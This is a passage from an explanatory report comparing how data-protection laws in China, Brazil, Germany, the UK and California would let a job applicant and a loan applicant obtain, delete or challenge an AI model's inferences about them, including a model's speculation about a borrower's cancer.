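| China | Probably, under a broad definition | Yes, including a copy | The shortest time necessary | The decision, on request, if it has a major effect |
| Brazil | Yes, if used to profile an identified person, and probably otherwise | Yes | Until the purpose ends, with exceptions | Criteria and procedures, on request, subject to secrecy |

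Suppose the applicant asks her prospective employer for an encrypted trace about her. An employer in Berlin would probably have to get the provider to decrypt it. An employer in London could argue that this goes beyond a reasonable and proportionate search. That argument is weak if she wants one conversation that the employer can find by her email address, and stronger if she wants every mention of her by every agent the company runs.

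In Los Angeles, the employer would have a better chance of arguing that the guess was never part of a profile. If it refused her request, she could complain to the state but couldn't sue under the Act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. She would have no rights under the Act if the employer were a public body, a charity or a small business below its thresholds.

If she did obtain the guess, she might want it deleted. The employer in Berlin or London would have to delete it once the employer no longer needed it. In California, the right to delete covers information that a business collected *from* the person. Bonta and Lee relied on the contrast between "from" and "about" to conclude that the right to know includes inferences, but that contrast counts against her, because the guess came from the model. She could still ask for a correction, or argue that the employer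 had kept the trace longer than necessary.

Marta would also have different rights after her loan was rejected. A UK lender would have to send its reasons with the rejection. A Californian lender might have no duties to her under the state's new rules, because the Act exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers. She would instead rely on the federal *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, which entitles people to the specific reasons they were refused credit. The lender could satisfy that law by citing "late rent payments" if that was the true reason, and she would not learn from the letter that the model had also speculated about her cancer.
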